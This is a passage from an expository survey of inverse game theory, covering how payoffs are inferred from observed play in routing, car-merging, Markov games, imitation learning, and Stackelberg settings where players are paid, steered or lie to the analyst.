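where k₁ and k₂ measure how well each company's advertising wins over the other's customers. For Pepsi, they use a variant that allows for word of mouth. A new budget counts as a mistake if, given the company's beliefs about k₁ and k₂, it would reduce that company's share. A linear program finds the beliefs that make the largest mistake as small as possible.

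| | Coca-Cola's advertising (k₁) | Pepsi's advertising (k₂) | Largest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola's beliefs | 0.066 | 0.057 | 1.8 points of share |
| Pepsi's beliefs | 0.036 | 0.022 | 1.1 points of share |

With these beliefs, if Coca-Cola had 60% of sales, it would expect to need a budget two thirds larger than Pepsi's to keep that share, because it has more customers to lose.

Coca-Cola's inferred beliefs are six to eight times as large as the estimates from an ordinary regression on the actual market shares, and Pepsi's are two to three times as large. Perhaps both companies greatly overrated advertising, but the model of their payoffs may also be wrong. It counts market share and ignores the cost of advertising, so a company in the model could always have done better by spending more. Maddux and colleagues did not test the beliefs on budgets after 1986.

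### Drivers and the price of anarchy

Traffic engineers usually write the travel time on a road as the travel time when the road is empty, multiplied by a function g of the road's flow divided by its capacity, with g(0) = 1. A widely used formula, which the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964, sets g(x) = 1 + 0.15x⁴. An analyst can instead infer g from traffic by assuming that drivers know the travel times and choose the fastest route. Every route that drivers use between two places must then take the same time.

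Suppose a highway takes 20 minutes when empty and carries 90% of its capacity, while a back road takes 25 minutes when empty and carries 50%. If g(x) = 1 + cx⁴, then

20 × (1 + 0.656c) = 25 × (1 + 0.0625c),

so c is 0.43, almost three times the standard value, and both roads take 25.7 minutes. Without a formula for g, many functions would fit. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey, describes a method that selects a smooth one, much like the smallest-norm rule for variational inequalities, and decides how much smoothness to require by testing the candidates on data left out of the fit.

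Once the analyst has g, they can compute how much time selfish routing wastes. The price of anarchy is the total travel time when all drivers choose their own fastest route, divided by the total under the best coordinated routing. If the highway has a capacity of 4,000 cars an hour and the back road 2,000, drivers' own choices put 3,600 cars an hour on the highway and 1,000 on the back road. A planner would move about 400 cars an hour to the back road. The highway would then take 23.6 minutes and the back road 27.6. The average would be 24.8 minutes instead of 25.7, so the price of anarchy is about 1.04. Drivers would not make this change themselves, because each of those 400 would lose two minutes.

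*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2016) applies this approach to eastern Massachusetts, using average speeds on more than 13,000 stretches of road for every minute of 2012. The researchers converted the speeds to flows, estimated how many people travel between each pair of places, inferred g, and computed the best coordinated routing. *Inverse Optimization* describes the result as one of the first empirical estimates of the ratio. The estimate depends on many assumptions. Converting speeds to flows requires a model of congestion, and nobody has observed the coordinated routing, so g has to remain accurate at flows that never occurred.

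Other estimates start from the Bureau's formula. Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong calculated in 2008 that selfish routing could waste up to 30% for trips across Boston. With cost functions of this kind, the price of anarchy can reach 2.15 in the worst network. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) lowers that bound to 1.70 for drivers who ignore any route more than twice as long as the shortest one, as commuters in Singapore seem to do.

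Barnabé Monnot, Francisco Benita and Georgios Piliouras also studied Singapore, where thousands of students had carried sensors that recorded their trips to school. They estimated a price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. They compared each student's trip with the alternatives and found that the typical student chose consistently from day to day and could have gained little by switching. This supports assuming equilibrium for a trip people make every morning, but not for the days after a road closes or a toll changes.

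## Games played over time: drivers, robots and learned rewards

A driver merging onto a highway keeps adjusting speed while another driver does the same. Inferring payoffs from this kind of play is harder than inferring them from a single decision, such as a commuter's choice of route each morning, because each move depends on what the driver expects both cars to do next.

### Markov games

In a Markov game, players repeatedly choose actions as the game moves between situations called states. The current state and everybody's actions determine each player's immediate payoff, called a reward, and the probabilities of the next state. A player's strategy, or policy, gives the probability of each action in each state. Players usually maximise the sum of their rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below 1.

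Suppose that after every save in the penalty kick, the kicker has a 50% chance of another shot under the same conditions. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley showed how to compute the value of each state in two-player zero-sum games like this one. His method starts with a guess for each value, solves each state as a one-shot game whose payoffs include the guesses, and repeats with the results as the new guesses. Starting from a guess of 0, the estimates of the kicker's chance of eventually scoring are 0.8, 0.88 and 0.888, and they approach 8/9.

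This works because all equilibria of a one-shot zero-sum game have the same value. In a general-sum game, a state can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the process may never converge. An equilibrium in stationary policies, which don't change over time, always exists. But Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that finding one is PPAD-hard, even approximately and even if the players take turns. A coarse correlated equilibrium is no easier to find when players take turns, because a mediator has no simultaneous moves to correlate. If policies may change over time, the analyst can pick a distant last round and work backwards, solving a linear program for a coarse correlated equilibrium in each state.

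### Two cars merging

In a continuous dynamic game, the state is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. At each moment the players choose continuous controls, such as acceleration and steering, and equations of motion give the next state. Each player minimises a cost added up over time.

Suppose that a car on a ramp and a car on the highway are due to reach the same point at the same moment. The ramp driver can speed up and arrive a seconds early, and the highway driver can slow down and arrive b seconds late. Both would like a gap of 3 seconds but dislike changing speed, so their costs are

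- ramp driver: θ₁a² + (3 − a − b)²
- highway driver: θ₂b² + (3 − a − b)²

In equilibrium neither can reduce their cost by a small change, so the derivatives are zero:

θ₁a = 3 − a − b and θ₂b = 3 − a − b.

These are the first-order conditions. If the ramp driver arrives 0.5 seconds early and the highway driver 1 second late, the gap is 1.5 seconds short, so θ₁ = 1.5/0.5 = 3 and θ₂ = 1.5/1 = 1.5. The ramp driver minds changing speed twice as much. (Only the weights relative to the gap matter, so its weight is fixed at 1.)

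A robot car can use the weights to plan. If the robot took the highway driver's place and held its speed, the equation for the ramp driver would be 3a = 3 − a, and the ramp driver would arrive 0.75 seconds early instead of 0.5.

In a full model, the first-order conditions apply at every moment, and extra unknowns track how a change in position or speed now affects later costs. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, assume that each driver commits to a whole sequence of controls at the start. A computer can then find an equilibrium by solving the conditions with Newton's method, or by repeatedly updating each driver's controls to the best response to the others'. Newton's method only solves the first-order conditions, so it may return a solution where no driver can gain from a small change in controls but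 some driver could gain from a large one.

### Estimating the weights from noisy measurements

One way to infer the weights is to guess them, solve the game and adjust the guess, as Ling and colleagues did for payoff tables. This is slow for games played over time because each new guess requires solving the whole game again.

A faster method puts the recorded trajectory straight into the first-order conditions and chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying them. If costs are linear in the weights, this is a least-squares problem that the analyst can solve separately for each driver. But the method assumes the recorded trajectory is exact, so measurement errors bias the estimated weights. Suppose the two drivers merge in the same way every day, and a camera measures each arrival with a typical error of 0.3 seconds. As the camera records more days, the least-squares estimates approach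 1.9 and 1.3 instead of 3 and 1.5.

Peters and colleagues also treat the true trajectory as unknown. They choose the weights and the trajectory together, so that the trajectory satisfies the first-order conditions exactly and lies as close as possible to the measurements. The fit therefore solves the game once, rather than again for every guess at the weights. In the merging example the errors average out, and the estimates approach 3 and 1.5. The problem is no longer convex, so the answer can depend on the starting point. They start from a smoothed trajectory that obeys the laws of motion but is computed without using the game.

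They compared their method with one that smooths the measurements in this way and then matches the first-order conditions. In the simulations, two cars crossed paths for 25 seconds. Each driver weighed five things: reaching a goal, keeping away from the other car, and avoiding high speed, sharp turns and hard acceleration. They tested the methods on 880 recordings at 22 levels of noise, using either full measurements or only positions and headings, without speeds.

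Both methods recovered the weights when there was no noise. As noise increased, the older method's estimates worsened quickly, while the new method's worsened slowly. The older method's weights sometimes gave a game that the researchers could not solve, so those weights were useless for prediction. This happened in 104 of the 880 cases with full measurements and 218 with partial ones, but never with the new method. The results were similar with five cars on a highway. The older method ran faster in the timing test with two cars.

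From the first five time steps of an interaction, the new method also forecast the next ten more accurately than the older method did from fifteen. The older method has to assume that the game ends with the last measurement. When one driver turned early to avoid a later conflict, the older method could explain the turn only by an extreme dislike of being near the other car, and it predicted that the two would quickly drive apart.

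All these drivers were simulated and had costs of exactly the form the methods assume, so the tests measure resistance to noise, not whether real drivers play such games. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* also uses a traffic simulator, SUMO, to study which of two cars yields at a junction without signals. One of its methods assumes a correlated equilibrium and fits two payoff ratios, along with the weights of a mixture of the five corners of the equilibrium set. The fit has six free quantities, but the data are four frequencies that sum to 1, so many games fit equally well. In 2025, Rohan Chandra and colleagues inferred the rewards of real pedestrians in crowds.

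### Rewards that fit one equilibrium

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards of a Markov game from the players' policies. The feasible reward set contains all rewards under which no player, in any state, could gain by switching to another policy while the others kept theirs:

V_i(s; π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(s; π′_i, π_−i) for every player i, state s and alternative policy π′_i.

Here V_i is player i's expected discounted reward from state s onwards, π_i is the player's observed policy, and π_−i is the other players' policies.

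If nobody randomises, the set has a simple form. Choose any number V_i(s) for each player and state.

- When everyone follows their policy, player i's reward is V_i(s) minus γ times the expected V_i of the next state.
- When only player i deviates, the reward is at most that amount, worked out for the next state that the deviation leads to.
- When anyone else deviates, the reward can be any number.

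Much of this freedom changes how the game would be played. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt as an example. An analyst who sees both hunters choose the stag knows only that neither would do better with the hare while the other hunts the stag. The following rewards fit:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
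| Hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the game with the inferred rewards, both hunters choosing the stag is an equilibrium, but so is one choosing the stag and the other the hare. In the original stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 8 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1, the one who chose the hare could gain 7 by switching to the stag. The inferred rewards therefore explain the observed play perfectly, but an equilibrium computed from them can still be very poor play in the original game.

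One remedy is to accept only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. That rules out the rewards in the table above, because both hunters choosing the hare is an equilibrium of the true game, but under those rewards each would rather switch to the stag. But the analyst would have to see or compute all the equilibria, and finding even one is hard in general.

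Freihaut and Ramponi instead assume that players also value randomness, so each player maximises reward plus a multiple of the entropy of their choices. The equilibria of these entropy-regularised games are logit quantal response equilibria, so the players' mistakes again help reveal their payoffs.

In their example, a shared stag is worth 3, two hares are worth 1 each, and a mismatch is worth nothing. The hunters' precisions are 0.5 and 1, and they choose the stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let x be the gain from choosing the stag instead of the hare when the other hunts the stag, and y the gain when the other hunts the hare. The analyst knows the precisions and that both hunters have the same payoffs. Dividing each hunter's log-odds by their precision gives

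- 0.89x + 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22)/0.5 = 2.53
- 0.78x + 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11)/1 = 2.09

so x is about 3 and y about −1, as in the true game. The misleading table, where x = 0, no longer fits. If the precisions were equal, the hunters would behave identically and the analyst would have only one equation.

With enough samples, the rewards estimated this way lead to policies where no player can gain more than ε in the true game by switching to a different policy. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows with 1/(ε²Δ⁴), where Δ is the lowest probability with which players use any action. If the rarest action has a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the bound is 10,000 times larger. They also assume that the analyst can try any combination of actions in any state and see what happens next, which is easy in a simulator but not on a road.

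The argument requires the regularised game to have a single equilibrium. The example above has one, but a stag hunt can have several when the players are more precise. The guarantee is therefore weakest for precise players, who also make the fewest informative mistakes.

Log-odds still can't determine a whole payoff table. To identify individual rewards, Freihaut and Ramponi therefore consider zero-sum games in which each reward is a sum with one term for each player's action. The penalty kick isn't such a game, because what shooting left adds to the kicker's reward depends on where the keeper dives.

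Other researchers narrow the set of possible reward functions differently. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects a single reward function with a multi-agent version of the maximum-entropy approach. Virk and colleagues assume that long-run payoffs are weighted sums of known features, which lets them extend their joint estimate of rewards and precision to zero-sum Markov games.

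### Crowds

With thousands of players, analysts can use a mean-field game, in which each player's reward depends on their own state and action and on how the whole crowd is distributed. Because no player can change the crowd alone, rewards are feasible if the observed policy is a best response when everyone else follows it too.

This condition depends only on rewards at the observed distribution of the crowd. If everyone drives at rush hour, the data show what drivers like about their routes at that level of traffic, but not what they would prefer on empty roads. To infer that, an analyst has to assume a formula for how rewards change with the crowd.

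Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, prove that some problems with only one decision-maker have the same structure. In their example, a captain who expects to make steering errors heads for the second-best port because the way to the best one passes dangerous water. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would wrongly rule out the captain's true rewards. The captain's objective depends on how often the ship visits each place, so the problem resembles a game against a crowd of identical captains.

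### Copying the players instead

A program may be able to play like experts without knowing their rewards. Behaviour cloning records how often the experts choose each action in each state and plays with the same frequencies. The method has good guarantees when a single agent acts alone, but these can fail in games.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, using the example of an app that recommends routes to drivers. They distinguish two goals.

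- **A small value gap.** If every driver obeys, each should do about as well as under the experts' recommendations. Cloning achieves this, because obedient drivers only reach situations like those in the recordings. If the copy's error rate is ε per step, the loss over H steps is at most proportional to εH².
- **A small regret gap.** No driver should have much more to gain by disobeying than under the experts. This depends on what the app would recommend after someone disobeys, which the recordings may never show.

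The penalty kick with rebounds illustrates the difference. Suppose an attacker can either take that shot, which scores 8/9 of the time, or pass to a teammate who scores 90% of the time. In equilibrium the attacker always passes, so the recordings never show the keeper facing a shot. A program that copies the keeper can match every recorded action and concede as often as the keeper did. But if it happens to dive left at every shot, an attacker who learns this will stop passing, shoot right and score every time. If the program dives left half the time because it has no data on shots, the attacker still gains by shooting, scoring 92% of the time instead of 90%.

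Tang and colleagues prove that even if the copy matches the experts' play exactly, a player's gain from deviating can grow in proportion to the length of the game. Letting the program practise in a simulator doesn't solve this, because a simulator shows where a deviation leads but not what the experts would do there.

Inferring rewards from the same recordings solves the problem only if the analyst knows enough about the form of the rewards. An analyst who knows that the keeper wants to prevent goals, and how often each shot scores, can compute how the keeper should respond to a shot without having seen one. But if the rewards could be any table of values, the recordings give almost no information about the entries for shots.

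### Asking the experts

Recordings are enough if the experts sometimes visit every state, but cloning's guarantee then worsens in proportion to 1/β, where β is how often they visit the rarest state. Tang and colleagues' MALICE algorithm removes this factor by giving more weight to states that a deviating player would visit more often than the experts do. Their BLADES algorithm instead queries the experts about what they would do in the states that deviations lead to. Both algorithms check every possible deviation, and each player has about 10¹² of them in a game with 20 states and two actions.

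Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, proved that any method that uses only recordings of the experts fails in some zero-sum game, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the state, so it is sometimes necessary to question the experts. Their algorithm MURMAIL does this without listing all deviations. It trains an opponent to steer play towards states where the copy differs most from the experts, asks the experts what they would do there, and corrects the copy. In tests on a small game, MURMAIL succeeded where cloning failed completely, but cloning needed less data when the recordings covered the relevant states.

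That paper suggested that cloning should work with enough data if no best response to the experts leads to unrecorded states. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) showed that this condition isn't sufficient, using a three-state counterexample that works like the attacker's choice. Shooting is a mistake against the real keeper, so the experts never do it and the recordings don't cover it, but it is the better choice against the copy. The recordings therefore have to cover the best responses to every policy that the program might learn, not just to the experts.

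They also reduced the number of questions. MURMAIL needs about 1/ε⁸ questions to reach an error of ε, so halving the error takes 256 times as many. The new algorithm, MAIL-WARM, first learns how to reach each state and then asks the experts about it. It needs about 1/ε² questions, so halving the error takes four times as many. No method can improve on that dependence on ε.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, identify a case where recordings are enough. If each expert's policy is best whatever the others do, like defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deviating player gains at most

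2nε/(1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of players and ε measures how much the copy's action probabilities differ from the experts' in the recorded states. With two players, γ = 0.9 and a copy that gets one decision in a thousand wrong, ε is 0.002 and the bound is 0.8, on a scale where the largest possible gain is 20.

For other games, their bound also depends on how far a player's best response can move when the others change slightly. In the penalty kick, the kicker's best response can jump from an even mix to always shooting right, which makes the bound useless even though the kicker gains very little. Entropy regularisation helps too, because it makes best responses change gradually. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that computing the smallest possible gain from deviating at a given copying error is PPAD-hard, even for someone who knows the whole game.

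## Learning a game by changing it

An analyst who only watches penalty kicks can't tell how much the kicker gains from fooling the keeper, or even whether the kicker wants to. In the zero-sum version of the game, the number k measures this gain, and every value of k fits the same play. An injury that changed the payoffs by a known amount would reveal k, but an analyst who controls the payoffs can make such a change without waiting for an injury.

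### A bonus for shooting left

Suppose the analyst announces a bonus for every shot to the left, worth as much to the kicker as an extra 0.06 chance of a goal. If the keeper dives left with probability q, the kicker is indifferent between the two sides when

v + k − 3kq + 0.06 = v − k + 3kq,

so q = 1/3 + 0.01/k. If k = 0.1, as in the original game, the keeper goes left 43% of the time instead of 33%. If k = −0.1, the keeper goes left only 23% of the time. The direction of the shift gives the sign of k, and its size gives the scale.

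The kicker still goes left half the time in equilibrium, because the keeper's payoffs haven't changed. An analyst who watched only the kicker would conclude that the money paid to the kicker had no effect.

A small bonus costs more in total because the analyst needs more kicks. Estimating k to within about 10% takes some 2,500 kicks with a bonus of 0.06, but only about 200 with a bonus of 0.2, which moves the keeper to 67%. The larger bonus reduces the total payment from 74 goals' worth to 20. With a bonus above 0.4, both players would always go left, and the analyst would learn only an upper limit on k.

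### Probing an attacker

A leader in a Stackelberg game can instead experiment with its own strategy. In the two-target example, the attacker switches from the terminal to the car park when the police guard the terminal more than two thirds of the time. Suppose the police don't know the attacker's payoffs. They guard the terminal half the time, and the attacker strikes there. They try three quarters, and the attacker goes to the car park. They try five eighths next, and keep testing the midpoint of the range that must contain the switching point. Each attack halves that range, so after ten they know the switching point to within a thousandth. That is all they need to choose the best commitment, even though they still don't know the attacker's payoffs.

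*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) extended this search to larger games. The space of the leader's mixed strategies divides into regions, one for each action of the follower, in which that action is the best response. The borders between regions are flat because expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities.

1. Try random commitments until each follower action has appeared at least once.
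2. For each action, keep an overestimate of its region, starting with the whole space.
3. While two overestimates overlap, try a commitment in the overlap. Then search by halving along a line from there to a commitment that drew a different response, until the response changes. That point lies on a border.
4. Test a few commitments close to that point to find the border's angle, and trim the overestimates.

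Once the leader knows the regions, it solves one linear program for each. If the leader has m actions and the follower has n, steps 2 to 4 take about mn²L commitments, where L is the number of digits of precision needed. Step 1 can take far more, because random trials rarely hit a very small region.

*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) replaced the random trials with a check of every corner of the overestimates. The number of commitments then stays manageable if either player has few actions, but with ten actions each, the bound on the number of corners is about 1.8 million. The paper also proved that the number of commitments must grow exponentially in the worst case, because an undiscovered region can lie at any corner.

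Their method assumes that the follower breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, removed this assumption by testing commitments just inside the corners, where there are no ties. They also found that the older method could need exponentially many trials if its random commitments had too many digits, so they limited the digits.

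Security games are easier because only the coverage of each target matters. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) gives an efficient method whose number of trials grows as n^6.5 for n targets. Peng and colleagues reduced this to n³. For ten targets, leaving out the factors for precision, that means 1,000 trials instead of about 3 million. Wu and colleagues cite a result that, if the attacker makes mistakes, three sufficiently different strategies, each repeated many times, are enough to learn the attacker's payoffs.

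### Advice that players may ignore

A navigation app isn't a player in the drivers' game, but it can give drivers advice and see who follows it. Alanqary and colleagues study a moderator who gives players private instructions, like the mediator of a correlated equilibrium, and observes whether they obey.

In the game of Chicken, the moderator announces that whenever it tells driver 1 to stop, it tells driver 2 to stop with probability s. If driver 1 is told to stop and expects driver 2 to obey, going is better than stopping once s exceeds 2/3. The moderator can find this threshold by varying s. A threshold of 2/3 means that driver 1 loses twice as much by going when driver 2 goes as it gains by going when driver 2 stops. Advice reveals only such ratios, whereas the kicker's bonus also revealed the scale of the payoffs because the bonus's size was known.

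With more than two actions, a player who always picks the best one reveals less. The moderator sees where the best action changes, but not how two actions compare when a third beats both. Alanqary and colleagues construct two games that differ in substance but produce identical best responses to every possible recommendation. If players sometimes settle for any action that is at least as good as the recommended one, the moderator can learn every game that has no weakly dominated actions, up to harmless changes and apart from special cases. But very precise players rarely settle. With three actions, a precision of 10 and payoff differences of up to 1, the bound is about 200,000 repetitions for a single comparison.

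A moderator that only needs players to follow its recommendations can avoid most of this work. It keeps the set of games that fit what it has seen, picks one near the middle of the set and recommends a correlated equilibrium of that game. When a player disobeys, it discards the games in which that player would have had no reason to disobey. The players' total gain from disobeying then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

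### Paying players who are still learning

The analysis of the kick game with a bonus assumed that the players had settled into a new equilibrium. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that players keep their regret low over time. Suppose a principal, the person making the payments, raises the payment for taking the back road until a driver switches to it. The moment of the switch may reveal little, because a driver who has already done much better than they would have by always taking the same road can choose badly for a long time and still have low regret.

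Their solution is to have the principal play a zero-sum game against the driver. The principal offers a payment between 0 and 2 for each road, with the two payments averaging 1. After each round, it lowers the payment for the road the driver took and raises the other. The driver tries to maximize the sum of payoff and payment, and the principal tries to minimize it. Both have low regret, so by the averaging argument from self-play, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the payments exactly cancel the driver's preference between the roads. If the highway is worth 0.2 more than the back road, the average payments approach 0.9 for the highway and 1.1 for the back road. The principal adjusts the payments using only the driver's choices, so it doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance.

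With several players, the principal studies one at a time. It signals each of the others to play a particular action and pays them 2 for obeying, which is more than they could gain by disobeying in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. Players must keep their regret low separately for each signal, so that credit they built up while obeying doesn't distort their choices when they are the one being studied.

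The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of joint actions, and as 1/ε² with the precision ε. No method can avoid the 1/ε², because a player who is allowed a little regret can behave exactly as if their payoffs were slightly different. If total regret can reach √T after T rounds, a precision of 0.01 takes at least 2,500 rounds. The payments can also add up over these rounds. Zhang and colleagues describe a game in which one player's favourite action makes the others' payoffs the same whatever they do, so the principal must pay that player in every round to see how the others behave when their choices matter.

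### Learning and steering together

A principal who knows the payoffs can also steer the players towards an outcome it prefers by recommending a correlated equilibrium and making small payments to players who follow the recommendations. Zhang and colleagues first learn the payoffs and then steer. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) do both at once in games with several moves, where the principal observes only how each round ends.

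To measure how much worse one action is than the best, they test two payments for choosing it, a quarter of the way in from each end of the range of possible answers. If the player chooses the action at least three quarters of the time, the payment is about enough or more. If the player chooses it at most a quarter of the time, the payment is too small or barely enough. Otherwise, the payment is close to the answer. This last result cannot occur in both tests, and each pair of tests shrinks the range by at least a sixth. When regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds, each of the first tests lasts 256 rounds. Once the range is down to 0.05, a test takes about 100,000 rounds.

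The full procedure repeats three activities:

1. **Learn.** In a small share of rounds, run these payment tests and update the estimates.
2. **Compute.** After every round, one algorithm adjusts the plan of recommendations to suit the mediator, as Yorulmaz and Başar call the principal. Another looks for the deviation that would gain a player the most under the current estimates, and the plan loses points for it.
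3. **Steer.** In all other rounds, draw recommendations from the average plan so far, and reveal each one only when the player reaches that decision. Pay a small bonus if everybody obeys, and a large one to a player who obeys when someone else doesn't.

With two players and 100 million rounds, learning takes 1 million rounds. In a game where no payoff exceeds 1, the bonus is 0.1 when everyone obeys and 160 for obeying alone. The mediator rarely has to pay the larger bonus, but players must believe that it would if required.

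The mediator must also know the rules, the odds of any chance events and a limit on each player's regret. Players must keep separate memories for the different tests, as they do with Zhang and colleagues' signals. Under these assumptions, the players' disobedience and the mediator's shortfall from its best equilibrium shrink roughly as T^(−1/4), and average payments as T^(−1/8). Halving the shortfall therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds, and halving the average payment about 256 times as many.

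Yorulmaz and Başar tested the procedure on simulated players. In a stag hunt, hunting the stag together was worth 1 to each hunter and hunting hares together 0.6. In 20 runs, the players learned almost immediately to obey the mediator. Its recommendations were close to random at first, and the players moved towards hunting the stag together as its plan improved. This was an easy test, since hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium that needs no payments. In ten runs of Kuhn poker, the disobedience, the shortfall and the payments all fell over 50,000 rounds after a rough start. These averages leave out the learning rounds, which are the most demanding part. Even Kuhn poker has 4,096 pairs of complete plans and up to about 98,000 payoff gaps to measure.

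### Players who lie to the analyst

Players who know that someone is studying them have a reason to respond falsely. Letchford and colleagues acknowledged this but ruled it out by assuming that the leader meets a new follower in every round or that the follower cares only about the current round.

In the commitment game from earlier, the follower can gain by lying. If the leader plays down with probability p, the follower earns p from right and 1 − p from left. An honest follower switches to right at p = 1/2, which gives the leader 2.5 and the follower 0.5. Suppose instead that the follower plays left unless p is at least 0.99. A leader who searches by halving will try 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and conclude that it must almost always play down. The leader then earns about 2 and the follower about 0.99. The false replies during the search lower the follower's payoff by about 4 in total, but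 the higher payoff afterwards makes up for this within nine rounds.

Such lies are not hard to find. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, prove that a follower can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly so, in several versions of the learning problem. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), a follower that doesn't know the leader's payoffs in advance can still learn the best payoffs to fake in polynomial time, by seeing how the leader would respond to various fake ones.

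One defence is for the leader to react slowly, which Nika Haghtalab and colleagues proposed in 2022 for followers who value future rounds less than present ones. Suppose each round is worth 90% of the one before. By playing left at p = 3/4, the follower loses 0.5 immediately and can gain at most 0.49 in each later round. If the leader waits 22 rounds before acting on the reply, the follower no longer benefits from this lie. It still benefits from smaller ones, so the leader has to allow for replies that are only approximately best. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) similarly makes the learned commitment robust to errors by followers who respond to a forecast of the leader's strategy. In the example, the leader would play down slightly more often than the apparent switching point requires.

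Low regret also limits how much a player can mislead the principal. In Zhang and colleagues' zero-sum game with two actions, if the average regrets of the principal and the player add up to 0.01, the errors in the estimated payoffs add up to at most 0.08. A player who wants to mislead the principal by more than that has to give up more payoff, but a patient player may accept this if the principal will use the estimates for years.

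### Experimenting on people

The police can't run the halving search at a real airport, because each response they observe would be an attack. Fare evasion and poaching provide many more responses, each less harmful, but these come from many people with different payoffs, so an apparent switching point may not match any one person's. Wu and colleagues note that even in less dangerous settings, so many interactions usually take leaders too long and cost them too much.

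In a market, a platform that pays some sellers to change their prices also changes the conditions for the sellers it is not studying. A company that wants to compare two rules may have only one market to try them in. People can also leave or object, and they may have a right to know about the experiment, but telling them gives them the chance to lie.

Payments can also change the preferences they are supposed to measure. All the methods that use payments assume that a payment simply adds to a player's payoff. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had several Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. If the fine had simply reduced the payoff from being late, fewer parents should have come late.
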